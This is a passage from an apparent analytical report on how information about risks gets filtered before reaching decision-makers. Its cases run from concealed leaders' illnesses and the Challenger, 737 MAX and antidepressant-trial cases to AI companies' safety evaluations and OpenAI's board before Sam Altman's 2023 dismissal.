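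The neuropsychiatrist Edwin Weinstein thought it "almost certain" that a healthy Wilson would have found a compromise on the treaty, and President Profiles' *Woodrow Wilson The treaty fight in the united states 1919 1920* makes much the same claim. Both claims are about the effect of the stroke, not of its concealment. Concealment could have caused the treaty's defeat only if someone would have acted differently on learning the truth.

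Vice President Marshall probably wouldn't have taken over, because he had privately decided to do so only if Congress declared Wilson incapacitated and both Wilson's wife, Edith, and his doctor, Grayson, agreed. Wilson did get a softened picture, because Edith and Grayson had warned his secretary, Tumulty, not to alarm him with pessimistic reports from the Senate. But he heard the case for compromise from people he trusted. Edith begged him to settle, and according to Time's *Heroes Wife's Story* he told her it was better to go down fighting than accept "dishonorable compromise". On 7 November he spent half an hour discussing the treaty with Hitchcock, who led the Senate Democrats. According to The History of the Twentieth Century's *1919 The United States IV* (2020), he said then that he was willing to compromise but would not accept Lodge's terms.

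Senators are the people who would most plausibly have acted differently had they known more. The treaty would have passed in March if seven of its 35 opponents had changed sides, and most of the 35 were Democrats following instructions in Wilson's letter of 8 March. Tumulty had drafted most of that letter, and some of the Democrats might have ignored it had they known who wrote it and how ill the president was. However, Hugh Young, one of Wilson's consulting doctors, had told the press about the clot and the paralysis in February, so senators knew a good deal by March. President Profiles adds that Wilson could still have refused to complete the ratification if the Senate had approved the treaty.

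Another objection is that Wilson was already refusing to compromise before his stroke in October. In *The Peace that Failed*, the historian John Milton Cooper (2020) attributes his stubbornness over Article 10 to conviction. Wilson thought the article was the heart of the whole settlement and the rest was detail that could change. His speaking tour in September was an attempt to bypass the senators by appealing to the public. This is a serious objection, but Wilson may not have been healthy even then, since he seems to have had smaller strokes in April and July 1919. He had also made concessions in Paris that spring.

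The stroke probably made a compromise less likely. Apart from those few Democratic votes, there is little evidence that concealing it had the same effect. The concealment more clearly prevented any informed decision about whether Wilson should stay in office.

### Sumner Redstone

Nobody could take Wilson to court to find out whether he was fit, and the repeated court cases over Sumner Redstone's fitness left the question unanswered.

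Redstone turned 92 in May 2015. He controlled two large American media companies, Viacom and CBS, through National Amusements, his family's cinema business, which held about 80 per cent of the votes in each but only about a tenth of the shares. Anyone who could get his signature could therefore replace the directors of either company. After a serious illness in 2014 he needed a feeding tube, and few people could understand his speech.

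For much of 2015 two companions, Sydney Holland and Manuela Herzer, ran Redstone's Los Angeles mansion. Relatives and nurses later alleged that the women had kept family members away and controlled his telephone calls, which the women disputed. Holland left at the end of August and Herzer in October. Redstone then signed papers replacing Herzer with Viacom's chief executive, Philippe Dauman, as the person who would make medical decisions for him. His daughter Shari, who owned the other 20 per cent of National Amusements and had often been at odds with him, became a regular visitor.

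Herzer sued in November 2015, arguing that Redstone had lacked the mental capacity to remove her. Legal capacity usually means the ability to understand and make a particular decision, so someone may be able to choose a carer but unable to run a company. Dauman, Viacom's chief executive, gave the court a sworn statement that he had recently found Redstone engaged and attentive. Redstone, as controlling shareholder, could dismiss Dauman, and Viacom's other directors had little independent evidence of Redstone's condition.

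The lawsuit produced evidence that no director had obtained. In January 2016 a geriatric psychiatrist working for Herzer's side examined Redstone and concluded that he lacked capacity, though an expert on Redstone's side disagreed. Within a week Redstone had given up the chairmanship of both companies. At the trial in May, the court watched about eighteen minutes of his recorded testimony. Redstone didn't answer when asked for the surname he was born with, but he made plain, with obscenities, that he wanted Herzer out of his life and Shari to look after him. Judge David Cowan dismissed the case without having to decide whether Redstone was fit to control two public companies.

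Eleven days later Redstone removed Dauman and another old ally, George Abrams, from the board of National Amusements and from the trust that would vote his shares if he died or became incapacitated. They sued in Massachusetts, and Dauman now claimed that Redstone lacked mental capacity and that Shari was manipulating him, which she denied. Dauman's two positions, taken about six months apart, each suited his interests at the time, so the other directors could learn little from either. Both could still have been honest, because very old men decline. Viacom's lead independent director, Frederic Salerno, complained that Redstone's representatives had refused to let the independent directors meet him. In June National Amusements moved to replace Dauman, Abrams, Salerno and two others on Viacom's board.

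The two sides settled in August 2016, before any judge had ruled on whether Redstone understood what he was signing. Dauman left with a package worth roughly $72 million. Shari became the dominant figure at Viacom and CBS, which merged in 2019.

A shareholder accused CBS's directors of paying Redstone millions for work he could no longer do, and in 2018 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed part of that claim to proceed. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether the allegations were true, but it suggests that directors who avoid asking about a controlling owner's health may later have to defend that choice in court.

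### Churchill and Yar'Adua

Winston Churchill's circle hid his stroke better than Wilson's circle hid his. Churchill, then British prime minister, had the stroke at a Downing Street dinner on 23 June 1953. His doctor, Lord Moran, and a neurologist drafted a bulletin that mentioned a disturbance of the cerebral circulation. Two senior ministers, R. A. Butler and Lord Salisbury, took the phrase out, so the public read only that Churchill needed a complete rest. Friendly newspaper owners kept the story out of their papers. For several weeks his private secretary, Jock Colville, and his son-in-law, Christopher Soames, handled much of his work.

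Churchill chaired the cabinet again in August, gave a successful party conference speech in October and stayed in office until April 1955. The arrangement did less visible damage than Wilson's, partly because senior ministers knew the truth and could make allowances. It also depended on luck, since Moran had feared that Churchill would not survive the first weekend, and nobody could have known in June that he would recover so well.

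President Umaru Yar'Adua of Nigeria flew to a hospital in Saudi Arabia on 23 November 2009, and his staff said that he had a heart condition. He did not send the National Assembly the letter that the constitution required to hand his powers to Vice President Goodluck Jonathan, so for over two months nobody could lawfully exercise them. The constitution also allowed the cabinet to declare him incapable by a two-thirds vote, and a panel of five doctors could examine him only after that vote. In January 2010 the ministers, whom he had appointed, declared him fit.

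In January 2010, a short telephone interview with the BBC was almost the only direct evidence that Nigeria's president, Umaru Yar'Adua, was alive. On 9 February the National Assembly accepted the broadcast in place of the letter it needed from him to transfer power, and made Vice President Goodluck Jonathan acting president. The legal reasoning was novel, but the decision ended the power vacuum. Two weeks later Yar'Adua's aides brought him home at night, and they still kept almost everyone, including Jonathan, from seeing him. He died in May.

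### The dispute over Joe Biden

Wilson, Churchill and Yar'Adua had illnesses that their doctors could identify, but no doctor has publicly diagnosed Joe Biden with a cognitive illness during his presidency. People disagree about whether there was any such illness to hide.

Jake Tapper and Alex Thompson's book *Original Sin*, published in May 2025, made the best-known case that Joe Biden's inner circle hid his decline. They interviewed about 200 people, mostly after the 2024 election and often on condition of anonymity. They describe a small group of family members and long-serving aides who limited access to Biden, scripted his meetings and dismissed concerns about him. Some cabinet members told them that they had seen little of him. The book appeared after the Democrats had lost, when many of its sources had a reason to shift blame onto his inner circle. Biden rejected its claims, and his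 spokesman replied that signs of age were not evidence of incapacity and that nobody had identified a decision Biden was unable to make.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on anonymous sources. Robert Hur, the special counsel investigating Biden's handling of classified documents, questioned him for about five hours in October 2023 and later reported that a jury would probably see him as an "elderly man with a poor memory". The administration released the transcript but withheld the recording, which became public only in May 2025. Biden's doctor, Kevin O'Connor, declared him fit for duty in February 2024 without giving him a cognitive test. In June 2024 about fifty million people watched Biden lose his train of thought in a televised debate, and he ended his campaign the following month. The debate was strong evidence about his ability to campaign but weaker evidence about his work as president.

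In October 2025 the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee published a report accusing Biden's aides of hiding his decline. It also argued that actions signed by autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature, were void without proof that Biden had approved them. The committee had questioned more than a dozen former aides. O'Connor and two others invoked their right not to incriminate themselves, and O'Connor's lawyers also cited patient confidentiality. The committee's Democrats called the investigation a sham and said the officials who testified had confirmed that Biden made his own decisions. Biden said the same. In a July 2025 interview he said he had made every clemency decision, although for large groups of prisoners he had approved the criteria, not each name.

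The majority showed that the White House kept poor records of how some approvals reached the autopen. It didn't identify a specific order or pardon that aides had issued without Biden's authority. There is also no proof that his closest aides privately thought him incapable. They may have believed what they told everyone else, as people who see someone age day by day often do. Few people seem to have had access to Biden, which would have made it harder for anyone else to correct the aides if they were mistaken.

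### Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment

When a delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 asked who would judge a president's disability, nobody answered him, according to U.S. Congress' *Presidential Inability*. It was also unclear whether a vice president who stepped in would become president for the rest of the term or only act as president while the disability lasted, as the lawyer John Feerick explained. A cautious man like Marshall had to consider that taking over might be irreversible. The Twenty-fifth Amendment settled both points. Section 4 covers a president who cannot or will not step aside:

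1. The vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments tell the leaders of both houses of Congress, in writing, that the president is unable to do the job. Congress can by law name another body to replace the department heads in this role, but it has never done so.
2. The vice president immediately becomes acting president.
3. The president can reclaim the powers by writing to the same leaders that no inability exists.
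4. The vice president and the same majority then have four days to object. If they don't, the president takes back the powers.
5. If they do object, Congress must assemble within 48 hours if it isn't already sitting, and normally has 21 days to decide. The president returns unless two-thirds of each house votes that he is unable to serve.

Nobody has ever used Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment. Its drafters made it difficult to use because an easier procedure would tempt a vice president to depose a healthy rival. Keeping a president from power over his objection takes a two-thirds vote of both houses, so just over a third of either house can restore him.

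Section 4 doesn't specify where the vice president and department heads should get their facts, require a medical examination, or oblige the president's doctor to tell them anything. Invoking it in 1919 would have required Marshall and six of the ten department heads. Marshall was unwilling, and the only doctor the department heads had heard from was Grayson, who reassured them. If they had acted anyway, Wilson's household could have sent Congress a letter denying any inability. Congress would then have had to rely on evidence such as Fall's favourable report. Arthur Link, who edited Wilson's papers, suggested that the amendment would have made no difference.

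Department heads also owe their jobs to the president. Until section 4 takes effect, he can dismiss one who starts asking questions, as Wilson dismissed Lansing. Congress could create a separate medical commission whose members would not depend on him for their jobs. But the commission would still need to examine him, and the people who controlled access to him could refuse.

### The doctor's duty

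Lansing thought the doctors had no right to secrecy, because their patient was "the president of the United States" and not just Woodrow Wilson. Most doctors would hesitate to agree. Patients who expect their doctor to disclose their condition may hide symptoms, and a leader who hides symptoms gets worse treatment, which is also bad for the country. The usual exceptions to medical confidentiality cover legal requirements and serious danger to other people. A president's failing judgement could endanger more people than an infection, but it doesn't clearly fall under either exception.

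Wilson's doctors disagreed about what they could say. In February 1920 Young told the press about the clot and added that Wilson was recovering well. When reporters went to Dercum, he declined to comment and said in *Public Diagnosis Vexes President* (Dercum, 1920) that all statements should come from Grayson. A few days later Arthur Dean Bevan, a former president of the American Medical Association, gave an opinion based on the published facts, which was reported under the headline *President Will Never Recover, Is View of Dr. Bevan*. Dercum, writing to Grayson (1920), called Bevan's statement even less ethically defensible than Young's. Dercum's rule left Grayson in sole control of the medical evidence, and the frankest public opinion came from Bevan, who was outside the case.

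Moran published his account of Churchill's illnesses in 1966, a year after his patient died, and many doctors still condemned him for it. Grayson, Woodrow Wilson's doctor, never published his records. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, his son eventually sent a large package of documents to the historian Arthur Link. Historians learned a great deal from both doctors' accounts, but they came too late to help anyone who had to make decisions while the leaders were ill.

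Grayson also hid the severity of the stroke from Wilson himself, according to *Wilson's hidden stroke*, a 2015 paper in the journal Neurosurgical Focus. Grayson noted in his diary that Wilson called him in at two in the morning on 13 April 1920 and talked for about two hours, partly about handing over to Marshall. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Wilson's stroke shows stakes of secrets about presidential health* (2014) quotes Wilson as saying that if he was "only half-efficient" he ought to hand over, and that the country could not wait through a long recovery. To decide, he needed an honest prognosis from his doctor, so Grayson's duties to his patient and to the public both called for telling him the truth. The next day Wilson met his cabinet for the first time since the stroke, and he remained president for almost eleven more months.

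## How were test results filtered before launches in other industries?

Grayson could reassure the cabinet partly because nobody could put a figure on Wilson's judgement. Engineers and drug companies do usually have figures before a launch, but the figures don't always reach the people who need them. NASA officials approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, and American regulators cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly, without seeing evidence that people further down the chain had. The regulator saw the trials of antidepressants, but the doctors who prescribed the drugs often did not.

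### Challenger and the 53-degree advice

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, whose seals failed and let hot gas escape. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, one behind the other. When the rocket ignited, the joint flexed open slightly, and a ring had a fraction of a second to move and seal the gap. Cold rubber is stiff and does this slowly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

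NASA approved launches through four levels. The manufacturers certified their parts to project managers, and the managers for the boosters worked at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston, was above the project managers, and Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters was above him.

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight, a year before, had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had got past some of them. That evening, in a conference call with Marshall and the launch site, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F.

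Marshall's managers objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that with a 53°F minimum they might have to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the manufacturer's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued with sketches and photographs of soot until they saw that they weren't persuading anyone. The senior manager in the room then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision, and one of them read out a recommendation to launch. When someone at NASA asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke.

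Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready. That night its engineers had to prove that the booster would fail, and they couldn't. No shuttle had flown below 53°F, so neither side could prove anything about 26°F, and the side with the burden of proof was bound to lose. Aghion and Tirole advise a superior who fears a disastrous project to approve nothing until the evidence rules the disaster out, but the managers on the call let the launch go ahead without that evidence.

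People who took part in the call disagree about how hard Marshall pushed. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, testified to the Rogers Commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its advice. Mulloy denied this and pointed out that Thiokol had asked for the break. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

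### What reached Aldrich and Moore

At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Aldrich and told him that the ships waiting to recover the spent boosters had run into heavy seas. They didn't mention that they had just spent more than two hours arguing about whether the boosters would work.

In his defence, Mulloy said that the O-rings were a matter for his own level, that the people responsible had resolved it, and that the launch broke no written rule. But after a shorter call that afternoon, Judson Lovingood, a Marshall deputy, had recommended telling Aldrich, and Reinartz confirmed to the commission that he himself had decided not to. Before dawn, Reinartz and Mulloy did tell Marshall's director, William Lucas, who was outside the formal launch chain, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold but that everyone now agreed there was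 no problem. Lucas also saw a signed fax to that effect. The fax accurately stated Thiokol's final position but didn't show that nearly all the company's engineers still opposed the launch.

Moore, Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would have stopped the launch if he had known. That was easy to say after the accident, but a no-launch recommendation from the company that built the rocket would have been hard to ignore. According to the Online Ethics Center, the commission learned of the conference call from McDonald.

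For at least a year, information about the O-rings had been losing detail as it moved up to senior managers. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis warning that low temperature made gas more likely to get past the rings. For the top-level review in February, the project's managers cut it to a single page that called the risk acceptable, and the Rogers Commission found that the report at that level did not mention temperature. That July, after a seal failed in another joint, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which in principle barred further flights until the problem was dealt with. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers.

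In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, understood that Marshall's head of engineering wanted old problems off the list. When the commission asked why he had written it, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, Marshall's staff recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that this was a clerical error. That may be true, but the closure removed the usual prompt to discuss the O-rings at the pre-launch reviews.

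Another warning did reach Aldrich directly. At 9 a.m. on the day of the launch, representatives of Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told him they could not assure him it was safe to fly with so much ice on the launch pad. Rockwell's division president thought his company had said no. Aldrich, who was in the room, understood the representatives to mean that there was a small risk nobody could quantify, and went ahead. The commission found Rockwell's wording ambiguous but still thought NASA's response questionable. Ice played no part in the accident, so the outcome did not show whether Aldrich was right about the risk. Even without a gatekeeper, a warning can lose its force if the person giving it hedges and the person hearing it is waiting for a plain refusal.

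### The flights nobody plotted

On the conference call, Thiokol's engineers argued that cold made O-ring damage worse. Someone replied that a flight at 75°F had also shown soot behind a ring. The managers then compared the flights with O-ring damage and found no obvious pattern in their temperatures, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F.

They had left out the flights that came back clean. The Rogers Commission put them back in:

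| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 | 15% |

Four of the seven damaged flights were cold and three were warm, so temperature seems to matter little if you look only at those flights. The pattern appears when you include the 17 undamaged flights, which were all warm. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 24 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 0.3 per cent. That figure somewhat overstates the case, because the line between cold and warm was drawn after looking at the results, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

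Nobody had hidden the flights without damage, which were in NASA's own records, but the engineers who opposed the launch hadn't plotted them either. People investigating damage naturally look at damaged parts, and here that was enough to keep both sides from seeing the pattern. A director who receives only an AI company's incident reports similarly couldn't tell whether a risky setting appears often in them because it causes failures or because testers use it often.

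The full table might not have stopped the launch. It shows that cold brought damage, but no earlier damage had destroyed a shuttle, and the table couldn't show how much worse the damage would get below 53°F. But it would have countered Marshall's main objection, that temperature had no clear effect. The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), 15 degrees colder than at any previous launch, according to extracts from the report in the Los Angeles Times (1986).

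### Concealment or habit

The Rogers Commission was troubled by what it saw as a tendency among Marshall's managers to contain serious problems instead of passing them on. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission's view was that the managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to inform senior officials.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes that her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, came out on the tenth anniversary of the accident. She first suspected that managers had broken the rules under pressure to launch, but she concluded that they had mostly followed them and that apparent violations, such as the waivers, were normal procedure at NASA. She attributed the accident to the "normalization of deviance". Each time the O-rings came back damaged, engineers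 and managers studied the damage and found a reason to think it tolerable, which made the next damaged ring seem normal. No single decision seemed reckless to the people making it, and she called the launch a mistake rather than misconduct.

Much of the commission's own evidence supports her. The designers had expected no damage to the rings. By 1984 NASA was accepting up to 0.090 inches of erosion, on the grounds that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a test, which left a margin of about 5 per cent. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. In August 1985 managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every case of O-ring damage in the joints. They recommended speeding up work on a solution but said that it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought the briefing detailed enough to require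 action before the next flight. It is hard to accuse the managers of concealment, since they gave this briefing five months before the launch.

Vaughan's explanation fits those years better than it fits the night before the launch. By then Thiokol's engineers had stopped treating the damage as normal, and Reinartz knew this but chose not to tell Aldrich. Vaughan could reply that the managers were applying their usual standard, under which an engineer needed data, not just a bad feeling, to stop a launch. Mulloy may also have honestly believed his claim that the matter was closed, having seen several damaged joints survive.

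Both explanations are probably partly right, and they call for different remedies. A separate reporting line to top officials, like the one NASA gave its safety staff after the accident, could have carried the engineers' objections to Moore on 27 January. It would probably have helped much less in August 1985, because the people closest to the problem were telling headquarters that it was safe to fly.

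### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave false readings. Software called MCAS, which relied on that single sensor, responded by repeatedly forcing the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines, mounted in a different position, changed how the aircraft handled.

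MCAS was originally meant for rare manoeuvres at high speed and could move the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The higher limit understates the change, because MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. It did so four times in the six minutes of the Ethiopian flight and more than twenty times on the Indonesian one.

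Boeing's engineers knew about the new limit. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff had known too, but that key certification engineers, and the officials who decided what training pilots needed, said they had not. A warning can therefore reach a regulator without reaching the officials there who need it.

The training officials agreed in 2016 to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, as Boeing pilot Mark Forkner had asked. That November, after the more powerful version of MCAS surprised him in a simulator, Forkner wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. If that was true, Boeing's own gatekeeper had outdated information. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group. Prosecutors also charged Forkner with fraud, but a jury acquitted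 him in 2022.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes an earlier attempt to conceal MCAS. An internal email from June 2013 recorded a plan to present it as part of an existing function to avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. This reframing didn't require anyone to falsify a test.

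Boeing also withheld an alarming test result from the FAA and the airlines. When MCAS activated unexpectedly in a flight simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose the problem and respond, and judged the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to share the result, but the committee called withholding it inexcusable and argued for a duty to disclose such results.

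The FAA allowed certain Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, to check the company's designs on its behalf. In 2016 one of them asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, as happened on both fatal flights. His colleagues dismissed his concerns or failed to look into them properly, and he didn't pass them on to the FAA. Another representative had agreed to the 2013 plan to play down MCAS.

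Even a clear warning might not have been enough. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing in several cases involving various aircraft.

The last omission came from a pilot rather than from Boeing or the FAA. The day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told them to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded the warning lights in the maintenance log but not the use of the switches, so the next morning's crew didn't know what had saved the aircraft.

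The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report in the tone of a prosecution. In announcing it, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Of these, only the managers' lack of transparency is filtering. Better disclosure would have helped pilots and regulators spot the danger, but Boeing's engineers had also assumed that pilots would cope. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, which the committee took as proof that the regulations were inadequate. A Delaware court later let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over their oversight of safety.

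### Antidepressants on paper

To sell a drug in the United States, a company has to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the trials it will rely on, including how it will measure success, before it knows the results. It then has to submit the results. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs for the FDA, realised that these files could show what the medical journals were missing.

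In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and four colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, covering 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients, with whatever the journals had published about them:

| FDA's reading of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
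| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The FDA judged 51 per cent of the trials to be positive. A doctor who read every published article would have seen 48 positive results out of 51, or 94 per cent.

Of the 36 disappointing trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published as successes, and three were published as disappointments. In the 11 articles that claimed success, the published methods departed from the ones the company had registered, so that a favourable analysis could replace the one that had failed. Non-publication and favourable rewriting mattered about equally. If those 11 articles had reported the results as the FDA saw them, 37 of the 51 published trials, or 73 per cent, would have been positive. Non-publication alone therefore accounts for the rise from 51 to 73 per cent, and favourable rewriting accounts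 for the rest.

The filtering also made the drugs look stronger. Researchers often express a drug's benefit as an effect size, the difference between the average scores of patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Turner's team calculated an overall effect size of 0.41 from the journals and 0.31 from the FDA's files, so the published figure was about a third too high. For individual drugs, it was 11 to 69 per cent too high. If scores on a depression scale had a standard deviation of eight points, the average benefit would be about 2.5 points based on the FDA's files and 3.3 points based on the journals.

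Each drug still did better than a placebo when the team combined all of that drug's trials, published or not. But some doctors and patients probably accepted side effects, or passed over other treatments, for a smaller benefit than they had reason to expect. These consequences were less dramatic than a crash and harder to see, because no single bad outcome could have revealed the mistake.

The team also couldn't tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit the missing trials or journal editors had rejected them. Editors tend to find null results dull, but they weren't solely responsible for the filtering, because other people wrote the eleven articles that presented disappointing trials as successes.

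The FDA could see the failed trials, but a worthless drug could still meet its standard by chance. It generally wanted two positive trials before approving a drug, and failed trials did not necessarily count against the drug. Suppose a worthless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of looking effective in any one trial. If the company runs two trials, the chance that both are positive is 1 in 1,600, but if it runs ten, the chance that at least two are positive is about 1 in 40. Public trial registers now make it easier for doctors, too, to find out how many trials there were.

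### How AI evaluations compare

Most of this filtering was within the rules, or the people doing it could plausibly say it was. Mulloy thought the O-rings were a matter for his level, Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, and no rule required drug companies to publish their failed trials in a journal. The people deciding what to pass on also had something to lose from a delay or a bad result. Thiokol had a customer to keep, Boeing was racing to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, and the drug companies had products to sell. An AI company preparing a release has similar reasons to avoid a delay or a bad result.

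An AI company has more freedom in choosing its tests, however. Antidepressant trials mostly compared a drug with a placebo on a familiar depression scale, so Turner's team could combine dozens of them. Boeing's ten-second result could be judged against the four-second assumption. AI evaluations have few such standards for comparison. When two companies report that they tested whether a model can break into computer networks, an outsider often can't tell whether one model is safer or merely had the easier test.

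Experience from earlier launches is also a weaker guide for AI companies. Thiokol's engineers could point to 53°F as the limit of their experience. A new AI model is usually meant to do things that earlier models couldn't, so almost every release goes beyond past experience in some respect, and warnings based only on this will soon sound routine. AI companies therefore seem prone to the drift Vaughan described, though her evidence comes from a single programme.

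The biggest difference from drug trials is that no public body routinely receives every evaluation an AI company runs, including abandoned ones and reruns. Turner could show that 51 per cent of the trials were positive, rather than the 94 per cent reported in journals, because the FDA had a list of all 74. If an AI company published 51 evaluations and 48 were reassuring, nobody outside it could check whether it had run another 23.

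## What did OpenAI's board learn about safety reviews before it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023?

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's directors seem to have had no list of safety reviews comparable to the FDA's list of every antidepressant trial it needed to judge. They relied mostly on Sam Altman, the chief executive they were supposed to supervise, for information, and some of what he told them was reportedly wrong.

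A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors were meant to put its mission of benefiting humanity ahead of profit. By autumn 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the AI-policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. On 17 November 2023 Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman, who returned within five days.

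Before releasing a powerful model, OpenAI was supposed to submit it to the Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel with Microsoft, its largest investor. This panel was separate from the board of directors, so the directors had to find out what it had approved.

Much of the evidence emerged because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now has a rival AI company, sued OpenAI and Altman. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. The evidence about the earliest incidents is weaker because it comes mainly from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

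| Date | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT without consulting its directors | Testimony |
| December 2022 | Altman tells directors that the safety panel has approved several GPT-4 features, and Toner asks for proof | Report by unnamed sources |
| Late 2022 | Microsoft tests GPT-4 in India before the panel has reviewed it | Report by unnamed sources |
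| 2023 | Altman tells the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that a model doesn't need the panel's review | Testimony |
| Autumn 2023 | Sutskever sends the independent directors a 52-page memo | Testimony and court exhibit |
| 17 November 2023 | The board dismisses Altman for a lack of candour | Document |
| March 2024 | OpenAI publishes the conclusions of an outside review | Document |

### GPT-4 and the test in India

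Shivon Zilis, a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the launch and the lack of communication, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness. But Toner had already said in 2024 that she learned of the launch from Twitter. OpenAI's staff saw ChatGPT as a modest research preview, and few people expected it to become so popular. Nobody has shown that OpenAI skipped a required review before releasing it.

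The directors' concerns about safety reviews began with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In December 2022, Altman reportedly assured them that the safety panel had approved several of GPT-4's features. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the two most contentious features, one that let customers train the model further for their own purposes and one that made it a personal assistant.

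This account comes from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker investigation, published in April 2026. A year earlier, Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal that the panel had approved only one of three features. The two accounts are consistent, but they may share sources. Altman might also have misunderstood where the reviews stood, which would be careless but not dishonest.

Toner could check Altman's statement because an approval leaves a record, but he had made no statement about the test in India for the directors to check. According to Hagey, they learned that Microsoft had run it without the panel's approval from an employee who stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it during the meeting. As in Dye's model, their silence gave the directors no reason for suspicion, because the directors didn't know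 about the test. Microsoft ran the test, and Altman may have thought it too small to bring up, but TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment among the red flags that led the board to dismiss him.

### Murati and the legal department

The best evidence that Altman made a false statement about a safety review concerns something he told Murati, not the board. In a recorded deposition played at the trial, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety panel. When asked whether he was telling the truth, as she understood it, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

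Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the head of legal. She testified that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. After checking with Kwon, she had the model reviewed.

Murati spoke to both Altman and Kwon, so her testimony is strong evidence that their accounts differed. It is weaker evidence that Altman lied, because she could only infer what he had been thinking. He might have misread a vague answer from Kwon, or heard the answer he wanted.

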